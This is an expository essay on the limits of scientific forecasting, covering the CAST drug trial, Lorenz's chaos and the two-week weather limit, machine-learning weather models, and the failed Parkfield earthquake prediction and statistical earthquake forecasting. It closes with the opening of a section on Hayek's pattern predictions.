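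*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the trial continued with moricizine and recruited higher-risk patients. The investigators stopped that part early too, because in the first two weeks more patients died or had a cardiac arrest on the drug than without it.

The drugs suppressed extra beats as expected, since the investigators had admitted only patients in whom they did so. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death, but that alone would mean the drugs made no difference to the number of deaths. Deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done something harmful, and the investigators said in their final analysis that they did not know what it was. Studying more closely how the drugs suppressed extra beats would not necessarily have revealed it.

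The investigators could measure the harm without identifying its cause because they had assigned the drugs at random. Randomisation makes the two groups similar, on average, in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought of, so the difference in deaths reflects the drugs' net effect.

### Checking claims about tendencies

If a tendency can be real without ever having a visible effect, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a claim about it is false. Economists say, for example, that printing money causes inflation "other things being equal". Cartwright and her colleagues describe the objection that such claims are empty, because they mean only that some things cause others "unless they don't".

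The philosopher Michael Strevens has an answer to the worry that claims qualified by "other things being equal" are uninformative. On his account, the phrase refers to a particular mechanism operating properly, such as the cistern in a particular bathroom, and the claim can be false of that mechanism. Julian Reiss, another philosopher, points out that the claim is uninformative again if nobody can say which mechanism it refers to.

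Critical realists reply that scientists can check tendencies in experiments. This is a good reply for gravity or magnetism, but in making it they concede more than they usually admit, because testing a tendency in a closed system requires forecasting what will happen if nothing interferes. Tendencies therefore support conditional forecasts, and scientists check tendencies by testing those forecasts.

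Where nobody can close the system, Lawson recommends looking for partial regularities, the rough patterns that appear in places and periods where one mechanism is stronger than the others. He also recommends studying contrasts by asking why one case differs from another that seems to share most of its causes. One of his examples is Britain, where productivity grew more slowly than in comparable industrial countries for much of the twentieth century. Causes that affected all these countries equally cannot explain the difference, so the search narrows to causes peculiar to Britain. Bhaskar adds that crises can make a society's mechanisms easier to see.

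A contrast is reliable only if the cases are otherwise alike. CAST was also a contrast, and randomisation justified assuming that its groups were alike. Mill pointed out that testing whether restricting trade makes a nation poorer would require two nations alike in everything except trade policy, and he doubted that anyone would ever find them.

Critics also worry that appealing to tendencies protects bad theories from refutation. Bhaskar himself gives the example of the tendency of profit rates in different businesses to become equal, which he says may never show itself. If profit rates converge, a defender can point to the tendency, and if they diverge, the defender can say that something counteracted it, much as an astrologer could defend a horoscope.

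Yet scientists are sometimes right to blame a counteracting cause. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, he proposed another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's motion without it. Both proposals were reasonable because Le Verrier said where to look.

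Bhaskar would accept part of this. He asked social scientists to avoid patching theories case by case and, where possible, to find independent evidence that their mechanisms exist. That evidence has to come from observations that could have turned out otherwise, so his request comes close to Douglas's requirement that an explanation lead to new tests. We can reasonably excuse a theory of society from forecasting particular events, but a theory that has never supported even a successful conditional forecast has little evidence behind it, however well it seems to explain the past.

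### What a forecaster needs besides the mechanism

In his essay on economics, Mill wrote that a perfect forecast would require knowing which causes are at work, knowing the law of each one, including how much effect it has by itself, and working out what they will do together. Anyone who could do this without error would have the gift of prophecy, he wrote, and everyone else can predict only with more or less probability.

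Mill thought listing the causes was the most dangerous step, because someone who overlooks one may reason correctly from all the others and still be wrong. Checking her reasoning will not reveal the missing cause, and the neater the theory, the less likely she is to suspect it. His remedy was to compare the theory's results with what happens, since a discrepancy, such as the extra deaths in CAST, is often the only sign that something is missing.

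The strengths of the effects have to be measured. Knowing that swimming lessons increase both skill and confidence does not tell a parent whether the lessons make a child safer. Someone has to find out how large each effect is, or measure the net effect directly by counting accidents. A strength measured in one place may be wrong in another, as Saini found with money and inflation.

The combined effect of several causes is easiest to work out when their effects add up, as forces do in mechanics. Mill assumed that this was true of society too, writing that the effect of any set of circumstances is exactly the sum of their separate effects. This strong assumption fails even for Cartwright's camellias. Rich soil might add ten centimetres of growth to a healthy plant, but it won't help if heat kills the roots, so the two effects can't simply be added.

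Forecasters can sometimes avoid all three steps by measuring the combined result, as the CAST investigators did. Their figures gave doctors good reason to expect more deaths if they kept prescribing encainide or flecainide to similar patients, even though nobody could explain the deaths. Without knowing how the drugs killed people, the investigators had little basis for saying whether other kinds of patients were also at risk.

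## Why do weather forecasts run out after about two weeks?

Meteorologists come closer than almost anyone to meeting Mill's requirements for a perfect forecast. They know the main causes of the weather, have equations for how those causes act, and can compute their combined effect. Yet a forecast for a particular day has almost no value when made more than about two weeks ahead.

### How a computer forecasts the weather

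At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating future weather from the laws of physics. The equations cover the motion of air, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between a gas's pressure, density and temperature, as Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) explain in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Together, these equations determine how the air at each place will change, given its present state there and nearby.

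Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid, calculates the change at every point over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation from the new values. In 2016, the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had over 900 million grid points, about 9 kilometres apart, and moved forward 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,920 steps. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than the distance between points, so modellers use approximate formulas for their average effect.

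The calculation also needs a starting state. Observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations have gaps and errors, so forecasters combine them with the previous short-range forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the previous forecast put the temperature somewhere at 12 °C, a thermometer reads 10 °C, and the forecast's typical error is twice the thermometer's. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its typical error gives the thermometer four times the weight, for an estimate of 10.4 °C. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. In practice they do it for the whole atmosphere at once, looking for the state that best fits all the observations made over several hours.

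Because the starting state is still uncertain, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different versions of it, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain to a town, forecasters can put the chance of rain there at 30%. They have more reason to be confident in a forecast if the runs stay close together than if the runs soon diverge.

A group from Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, for days that had already passed. A group in Stockholm made the first forecasts of future weather in 1954. Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead have since improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The usual measure is the correlation between the forecast and actual pressure patterns about five kilometres up, after subtracting what is normal for the season. Forecasters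 consider a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60%. Forecasting services check their results every day, so thousands of outcomes support their claim to skill.

### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Around 1960, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a simplified weather model with 12 variables on a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To examine one run more closely, he typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the computer. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, which looked nothing like the weather in the original run. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) reprints his account.

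Lorenz suspected a faulty vacuum tube. Then he noticed that the two runs began almost identically and that the difference between them doubled about every four days. The printout gave only three decimal places, but the computer had been calculating with more. Rounding to three places changes a number by at most 0.0005. If the variables were around 1 in size, an error of 0.0005 would take 11 doublings, or about 44 days, to grow as large as the variables themselves. This fits Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance between the runs disappeared in the second month.

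The model involved no chance, so the same starting numbers always gave the same weather. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate the outcome, as they did here. Lorenz published the result in 1963 using an even simpler model with three variables. Someone who knew his equations perfectly, but knew the starting state to only three decimal places, could forecast no more than a few weeks ahead.

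Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 128 times its starting size. That takes seven doublings, so the forecast lasts 14 days. If better instruments halve the starting error, it takes one more doubling to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts 16 days.

Each further halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days. A 30-day forecast would need a starting error 256 times smaller than today's, and a 60-day forecast would need one about 8 million times smaller. That would be extremely expensive, but chaos of this sort sets no final limit on how far ahead we can forecast. The solar system is chaotic too, but errors in predicting it take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can still forecast eclipses.

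### Why better measurements eventually stop helping

Lorenz made a stronger argument in 1969. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from storm systems thousands of kilometres across to small gusts. Errors in the smaller motions grow faster and then spread to the larger ones. Once forecasters have measured the large motions well, the remaining error lies in the small ones, where it doubles more quickly, so halving it extends the forecast by less than before.

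If the first halving adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one, the next half a day, and so on, the total gain is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds four days.

| Starting error | Forecast lasts, if errors always double in two days | Forecast lasts, if each halving buys half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 14 days | 14 days |
| 1/2 | 16 days | 16 days |
| 1/4 | 18 days | 17 days |
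| 1/8 | 20 days | 17.5 days |
| 1/1,024 | 34 days | just under 18 days |

These figures are illustrative, but the argument does not depend on each gain being exactly half the last. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives a more realistic version. The time an error takes to spread from motions of one size to motions twice as large depends on the energy of the smaller motions. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so a larger k means smaller motions. If the energy is proportional to k to the power −p, the time is proportional to k to the power (p − 3)/2. For turbulence, and for atmospheric motions up to a few hundred kilometres across, p is about 5/3, so each halving of size multiplies the time by 2 to the power −2/3, or about 0.63. The sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … comes to about 2.7, so an error in infinitely small motions would reach the largest motions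 in the series in only about 2.7 times as long as the final step takes. If p were 3 or more, the times would not shrink and the sum would have no limit.

Lorenz later illustrated the effect of small motions with a butterfly whose wings might set off a tornado. People now often use "butterfly effect" for any chaotic error growth, but *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) reserves the term for the 1969 argument. The paper notes that nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid motion have such a limit on prediction. Evidence from simulations and actual forecasts suggests that the atmosphere behaves approximately as if they do. The effect is stronger on some days than others, and an ensemble of forecasts can show in advance when it will matter.

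Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used the ECMWF model to estimate the limit in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* They ran ten forecasts from each of six dates, three in winter and three in summer, giving the ten slightly different starting states. In one set of runs these differences were as large as forecasters' actual uncertainty, and in another they were a tenth as large. The ten forecasts for a given day differed as much as randomly chosen days of the season after 10 to 12 days with realistic uncertainty, and after 14 to 15 days with a tenth of it. By then, the forecasts gave no information about the day's weather beyond what the time of year implies.

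The tenfold cut in starting error added three to five days, less than the six-plus days expected if errors always doubled in two days. To estimate the effect of further cuts, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula in which the error ε, as a share of its maximum, grows at the rate (αε + β)(1 − ε). The α term represents ordinary doubling, and the β term represents errors arriving from small motions such as thunderclouds, which make the error grow even when ε is practically zero. Starting from an error of one ten-billionth of the maximum, the formula gave almost the same curve as the tenfold cut, so further cuts would add only hours or minutes.

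This experiment measures how long a model can forecast its own simulated weather. The real limit is different if small-scale errors grow faster or slower in the atmosphere than in the model. A second model with grid points 3 kilometres apart gave similar results over ten days, but Zhang and colleagues could run it for only one pair of simulations. They estimated that the limit is shorter for smaller weather features, at less than three days for those under 200 kilometres across and less than ten days for those under 1,000 kilometres.

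Forecasts of local weather may often fail today because of errors in the large weather systems rather than in small motions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the largest scales. Better observations can correct such errors, which fits the estimate that halving today's starting error would extend forecasts by about two days.

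Knowing how errors grow has also let meteorologists predict how much their forecasts could improve. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz compared ECMWF forecasts made at different ranges for the same day and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, the useful range did grow from seven days to about ten over the following three decades or so.

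### Forecasts without the equations

Researchers have recently built weather models by training neural networks on about 40 years of past weather, without putting in the equations. Each network learns to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into its state 6 to 24 hours later, and it forecasts further ahead by taking its own output as the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, with far less computing. Several forecasting centres, including the ECMWF, now use them operationally.

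Many experts had thought this impossible. One earlier method was to search the records for a day like today and assume the weather would develop the same way, but by one estimate this would take 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the atmosphere changes, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to storms in another.

These models show that a forecaster can do very well without writing down any physics. But they still benefit from physicists' knowledge, because the past weather in their training data comes from a physics-based model that meteorologists continually corrected with observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also note that the networks do poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training data. One would expect a model with the right mechanism to do better on such extremes.

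The networks also lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four of them with an ECMWF physics model and found that they forecast well but did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on the complete data reproduced the toy atmosphere's behavior, including its rapid error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

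They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading weather network that comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version showed something much closer to the butterfly effect, but was useful for only 2 days. Some of that loss may come simply from the one-hour version taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. Still, the toy experiments support their explanation that the networks learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without the errors that small motions bring. A network's insensitivity to tiny errors is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere is insensitive to them.

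Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used a neural network called GraphCast to forecast the weather from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases where they adjusted the starting state to match 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, well past the two-week limit.

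Vonich and Hakim knew the outcome when they chose the starting states, so these were not forecasts. In a chaotic system, small adjustments to the start have large effects later, and someone who knows the outcome can choose adjustments that lead to it. Vonich and Hakim reply that GraphCast had to match the real weather at every six-hour step, and that there were far fewer numbers to adjust than to match. They also found a physically sensible pattern in the adjustments, which on average strengthened the circulation of air in the tropics. They infer that large-scale weather may be predictable for a month, and that small errors may affect it less than Lorenz thought.

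When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. They also tried adding only the average adjustment to every starting state, which is closer to what a forecaster could do in advance, and this reduced the error by only 1–2%. The result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit, but it does not yet justify forecasting the weather a month ahead.

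### Why next July is easier to forecast than next month's weather

In Europe, next July will be warmer than next January. Anyone can make this forecast, months beyond the limit for daily weather. The difference comes from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which gives the northern hemisphere more sunlight in July, so the forecast doesn't depend on the present state of the atmosphere.

Lorenz (1975) distinguished two kinds of climate prediction in *Climatic Predictability*. One starts from the present state and says what will come next, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. The other says how the weather's averages and other statistics would differ under different outside conditions, and his example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. This second kind is a conditional forecast because, as he pointed out, it doesn't tell us what will happen unless we also predict that carbon dioxide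 will double.

Chaos limits forecasts based on outside conditions much less than forecasts based on the current weather. Errors in a weather forecast stop growing when they are as large as the difference between two randomly chosen days of the season. If we start a model twice from slightly different states, the two runs will soon diverge and give different weather for 10 July, but both will produce a typical July. Outside conditions such as sunlight determine what a typical July is like.

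Carbon dioxide works in a similar way. It absorbs some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so adding more warms the planet until the heat escaping to space again balances the incoming sunlight. This warming doesn't depend on today's weather. Since Lorenz wrote, the concentration of carbon dioxide has risen by more than a quarter and the world has warmed by about 1 °C.

However, the effect has to be large compared with the weather's own variation. Suppose a city is warming by 0.3 °C per decade, and its average July temperature typically differs from the trend by 1.5 °C in either direction. If the variation follows a bell curve and is independent from year to year, the chance that July ten years from now will be warmer than this July is only about 56%. For a July 50 years from now, it is about 76%. But a 30-year average of July temperatures is almost certain to be higher half a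 century later. Knowing the warming trend therefore justifies a confident forecast about averages over decades, but it barely helps predict whether next summer will be warmer than this one.

Some forecasts fall between Lorenz's two kinds. The ocean's surface temperature changes slowly and affects the weather above it. Forecasters can predict the warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific three to four months ahead. From that they can infer something about the coming season's weather in places the warming and cooling affect, though not about any particular day.

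Outside conditions may also not determine the climate. Lorenz described systems that can have two or more lasting climates under the same conditions, depending on how the system started. Some simple climate models, for example, can have either an ice-age climate or a warm one under the same sunlight. Lorenz did not know whether this was true of the real climate. He also warned that formulas fitted to today's climate, such as one relating temperature to how much sunlight the Earth reflects, might be wrong for an ice age.

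A long-range forecast based on outside conditions is therefore justified if it predicts averages or frequencies instead of particular events, and if the system would reach much the same averages from any plausible starting state. The forecaster must also know the effect of the conditions well enough to say that it will exceed the system's own variation, and must either forecast the conditions themselves or make the forecast conditional on them. Anyone who thinks the long-run outcome of AI is easier to forecast than the path to it needs reasons of this sort.

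The forecast about July meets all these requirements, and thousands of years of experience support it. Nobody has a comparable record for a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the forecast that it would warm the planet relies much more on physics. The date of the doubling is harder to forecast, because it depends on how much coal, oil and gas people decide to burn.

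## Why can seismologists not predict earthquakes?

Seismologists understand well what causes earthquakes, but they cannot measure the present state of a fault and calculate what it will do next, as meteorologists can for the atmosphere. Along the San Andreas fault in California, the Pacific plate moves past the North American plate at about 3.5 centimetres a year. Ten or twenty kilometres down, the two sides slide past each other steadily. Nearer the surface, parts of the fault stick and build up strain until they slip.

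Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) that an earthquake prediction must give a date, place and magnitude, and be reliable and accurate enough to justify the cost of acting on it, for example by evacuating a city. Seismologists can usually give only the probability of an earthquake over a period of years, but in the 1980s some thought they could make a prediction for one particular place.

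### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, pointed out that earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. The last two were very similar. In each case, a smaller earthquake nearby, called a foreshock, came 17 minutes before the main shock.

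The mechanism seemed to explain the interval between earthquakes. Bakun and Lindh described a stuck patch of fault, about 25 kilometres long, that slipped about 60 centimetres in each earthquake. They assumed that plate motion loaded it at 2.8 centimetres a year, so it would take about 21 years to build up enough strain for the next one.

The 1934 earthquake did not fit, since it came only 12 years after the one before. Bakun and Lindh suggested that an earlier foreshock had set it off prematurely, and left it out of their calculation. They numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to the other five dates, which gave

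year = 1836.2 + 21.71 × number.

This line puts the fifth earthquake in about 1945 and the seventh in early 1988. Bakun and Lindh calculated a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years and concluded that the next earthquake should come before 1993. Their model allowed for early earthquakes but not for late ones.

In a note, they warned that the 95% figure meant little because it rested on so few dates. Another method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. Assuming that earthquakes happen at random, once every 21.9 years on average, gave 31%, a reasonable baseline. The US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council nevertheless approved the 95% forecast, the first it had ever approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*.

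Researchers then installed many instruments in the area, hoping to record warning signs. A laser measured the distances between points on either side of the fault several times a week, to within about a millimetre over five to eight kilometres. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock being squeezed by one part in a billion. The researchers had some reason to expect a warning, because an irrigation pipe crossing the fault had broken nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, and in laboratory experiments rocks slide slowly before they slip suddenly.

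The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the forecast expired. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that it had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected stretch of fault, so Bakun and Lindh were right about the place and the size. But it had no foreshock like those of 1934 and 1966, and the instruments recorded nothing unusual beforehand.

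The date was also hard to reconcile with simple versions of the mechanism. If a fault slips whenever stress reaches a fixed limit, the earthquake should have come once the strain released in 1966 had built up again, which happened long before 2004. If each earthquake instead releases all the strain accumulated since the last one, the 2004 earthquake should have been much larger, since 38 years at 2.8 centimetres a year comes to more than a metre of slip. Some researchers think a nearby earthquake in 1983 reduced the stress at Parkfield, but they estimate that this delayed the next earthquake by a few years at most.

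The regular intervals may have been partly an illusion. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the forecast rested on selected data, and that an earthquake matching its loose description was fairly likely to happen by chance. One failed forecast is not enough to judge a method, but Bakun and Lindh had found their pattern in six dates and discarded the one that fitted worst, so the evidence for it was weak even before 1993.

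### Haicheng and Tangshan

On 4 February 1975, an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of the buildings in Haicheng, a city of 90,000 people in north-eastern China. Officials had already told people to leave their homes. In an account published by the USGS, the leader of an American delegation to China called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement" and thought there might have been 100,000 casualties without it.

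The achievement now looks smaller. Early reports said that very few people had died, but Geller and colleagues cite an official Chinese publication from 1988 that gives 1,328 deaths. They add that believing in earthquake prediction was a political duty in China at the time, which may have influenced the reports. More importantly, a swarm of small earthquakes, many strong enough to feel, had begun more than 24 hours earlier. These foreshocks prompted the evacuation, according to the USGS list *Historic Earthquakes*. Kelin Wang and three colleagues, who studied Chinese records and interviewed witnesses, reported in 2006 that officials had issued forecasts for the coming months but no official short-term prediction. The warning saved lives, but it depended on foreshocks, which most large earthquakes do not have.

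Officials gave no warning before the earthquake that killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan in July 1976. The Taipei Times (2006) reports claims that they had ignored experts, including a local seismologist who predicted in writing an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more between 15 July and 5 August. The earthquake fell within those dates, but it released thousands of times more energy than one of magnitude 5. To judge the prediction, we would also need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms.

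*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020) counted all the anomalies reported before the two disasters, such as changes in well water, ground level and magnetism, and found that they became more and more frequent. But the researchers knew when and where the earthquakes had happened. A fair test would apply the same count to many places and periods, including those in which no earthquake followed.

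### Why the mechanism gives no dates

The stuck patch at Parkfield lies 3 to 8 kilometres underground. Instruments at the surface can show how fast strain is building up on it, but not how close the fault is to slipping. If the stress on a fault rises by one unit a year, and seismologists know how far it is below the breaking point only to within 10 units, they can date the next earthquake only to within 10 years. The breaking point also varies from place to place along the fault, and stress from other earthquakes can bring the slip forward or delay it.

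Even someone who saw an earthquake begin might not know how large it would become. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the 2004 earthquake probably started in a patch less than 30 metres across. Whether a rupture stops after 30 metres or continues for 25 kilometres depends on the stress and strength of the rock ahead of it. Small differences in these conditions can decide the outcome, as they do in chaotic weather, but seismologists cannot observe the rock's initial state as meteorologists can observe the atmosphere's.

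In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997), Geller and his co-authors compare earthquakes to car accidents. We can estimate how many accidents will happen, but not when and where each one will. Speeding often comes before an accident, but it rarely leads to a serious one. Once a crash has begun, its severity depends on how the cars and drivers happen to interact.

Large earthquakes are also too rare for seismologists to learn quickly from their mistakes. Weather forecasters can check 30 daily forecasts in a month. At Parkfield, where earthquakes are unusually frequent, seismologists would have to wait more than 600 years for 30 outcomes.

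### Is prediction impossible?

Geller and colleagues concluded in 1997 that individual earthquakes are probably inherently unpredictable. They argued that large earthquakes would be predictable only if they arose from a special state of the fault. But the numbers of earthquakes of different sizes follow one smooth curve, which suggests that large earthquakes are small ones that happened to keep growing. On this view, the Earth's crust is always close to failure, and any small earthquake has some chance of becoming a large one.

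Their other argument was that a long search had failed. Researchers had claimed to find thousands of warning signs, nearly always after the earthquake had happened. A group of prediction researchers asked for the best candidates and set criteria for judging them, and none of the 31 nominations met all the criteria.

The seismologist Max Wyss replied in *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* that 10–30% of large earthquakes have foreshocks days to months beforehand, which he took as evidence of a preparatory process that someone might learn to detect. He added that a large earthquake cannot happen where strain has not built up, regardless of the behavior of small earthquakes. Richard Aceves and Stephen Park objected that geophysical prediction methods were only a few decades old, and that too few earthquakes had occurred near the instruments to settle whether prediction is possible.

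Geller and his co-authors answered that nobody can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the larger one happens. This is a strong argument against anyone hoping to issue warnings, but it doesn't prove that no other signal exists. Wyss is right that accumulated strain matters, and that a smooth curve of earthquake sizes is compatible with some faults being closer to slipping than others. But Parkfield shows that this helps little in predicting dates, because the fault had regained its strain and then did not slip for years. The case against prediction in practice is much stronger than the case that it is impossible in principle, though Geller and his co-authors thought the distinction made no practical difference.

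### A signal in the last two hours?

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported a possible warning sign in 3,026 GPS station records covering the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip slowly where the earthquake was about to start. They then added up how far the stations had moved in those directions. The total rose during the last two hours before the earthquakes, as it would if large earthquakes begin with slow slip that speeds up.

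Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis after removing the errors that neighbouring GPS stations share. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, the two-hour signal disappeared. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to make the correction.

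They defended the signal by arguing that the correction can also remove real movement. When they added an artificial signal to a sample of real noise, the correction erased it, but they acknowledged that with most other samples the correction made the artificial signal easier to see. They also shuffled the expected movements among the stations that recorded each earthquake, and only 6.5% of the shuffled versions gave a signal as strong as the original. This favours their interpretation, though not decisively, and the shuffled versions still rose enough to suggest that shared errors caused much of the original signal.

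Tiltmeters, which measure the slope of the ground, provide an independent check. Hirose, Kato and Kimura, in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, combined tiltmeter records in a similar way for the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 and found no acceleration in the two hours before it struck. According to the University of Tokyo's Earthquake Research Institute (2025), the GPS signal implied slow slip equal to an earthquake of magnitude 6.9, and the tiltmeters would have detected anything above about 6.4. This is strong evidence against the signal for this earthquake, but the tiltmeter study did not cover the other 89.

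Even a real signal of this kind would not yet provide a warning. Bletery and Nocquet had to combine data from many earthquakes to see it, and they used each one's location and direction of slip, which nobody knows beforehand.

### What seismologists can forecast

Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes will happen. According to the USGS, they can count past earthquakes on a fault or, if the record is too short, use the speed at which the fault's two sides move. If a fault moves 5 millimetres a year and a large earthquake there takes 1.5 metres of slip, such earthquakes should happen about every 300 years. Assuming a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/300), or about 10%. Engineers can use this figure to decide how strong to make a building without knowing when an earthquake will happen.

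Small earthquakes also reveal how often larger ones should happen. Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found in the 1940s that

log N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or above, the logarithm is to base 10, a measures how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. Suppose a region has ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or above. With b = 1, log 10 = a − 5, so a = 6. For magnitude 6, log N = 0, which means one a year, and for magnitude 7, log N = −1, which means one a decade.

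| Magnitude at least | Average number | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 a year | almost 100% |
| 6 | 1 a year | almost 100% |
| 7 | 1 a decade | 63% |
| 8 | 1 a century | 10% |

The last column assumes that earthquakes happen independently of one another. The results also depend on b. The region has an earthquake of magnitude 7 or above about every six years if b is 0.9, and about every 16 years if b is 1.1. The law is a pattern fitted to data, and Geller and colleagues show that it overestimates how often the very largest earthquakes happen. The last row would be wrong for a region whose faults are too short to produce a magnitude 8.

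An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. In 1894 Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. The modern form of his law gives the rate after t days as K/(t + c)^p, where p is usually about 1, and K and c are constants fitted to the data. If K = 100 for aftershocks of magnitude 3 or above, c = 0.1 days and p = 1, the law gives about 240 aftershocks on the first day, 10 on the tenth and one on the hundredth. By the Gutenberg–Richter law with b = 1, about one in a hundred of these will reach magnitude 5, so the chance of one that large is about 10% on the tenth day and 1% on the hundredth.

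In 1988, Yosihiko Ogata extended Omori's law into the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, in which every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more. Larger earthquakes trigger more of them, and the triggering becomes less frequent over time according to Omori's law. The remaining earthquakes occur at a steady background rate. In the model's usual form, the sizes of triggered earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, so occasionally one is larger than the earthquake that triggered it. A foreshock in ETAS is just an earthquake that happened to trigger a larger one. In California, roughly one earthquake in twenty is followed by a larger one nearby within days.

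Researchers have tried to improve on these models with neural networks. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained one with 13,451 adjustable numbers to forecast where aftershocks would occur, based on the changes in stress that the main shock caused. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the network scored 0.85, while a standard rule based on the physics of friction scored 0.58. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers.

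Tests on timing have given mixed results. In 2023 Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues reported that their network forecast better than ETAS when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. In 2024 Samuel Stockman, Daniel Lawson and Maximilian Werner compared several networks with a carefully fitted ETAS model on Californian records from 1971 to 2021, and none of the networks did better. ETAS and these networks forecast from the times, places and sizes of past earthquakes and use no measurements of stress on the fault. They can forecast a higher probability of an earthquake after others have occurred nearby, but they have little data to use before the first one.

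## What can a theory forecast when it cannot forecast particular events?

Seismologists can forecast roughly how many earthquakes of each size a region will have by counting past ones. Counting is not enough for a system such as a market, where the result depends on what millions of different people know and how they deal with one another. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a theory of such a system could still make useful forecasts, as long as nobody claimed too much for it.

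### Patterns instead of particulars

Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), uses the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew how alert each player was at every moment, and the state of their hearts, lungs and muscles, we could probably predict who would win. Nobody can find this out, so the result is unpredictable. But someone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one they are watching, and can then say what kinds of moves to expect and what kinds will not happen. Hayek called these forecasts pattern predictions.

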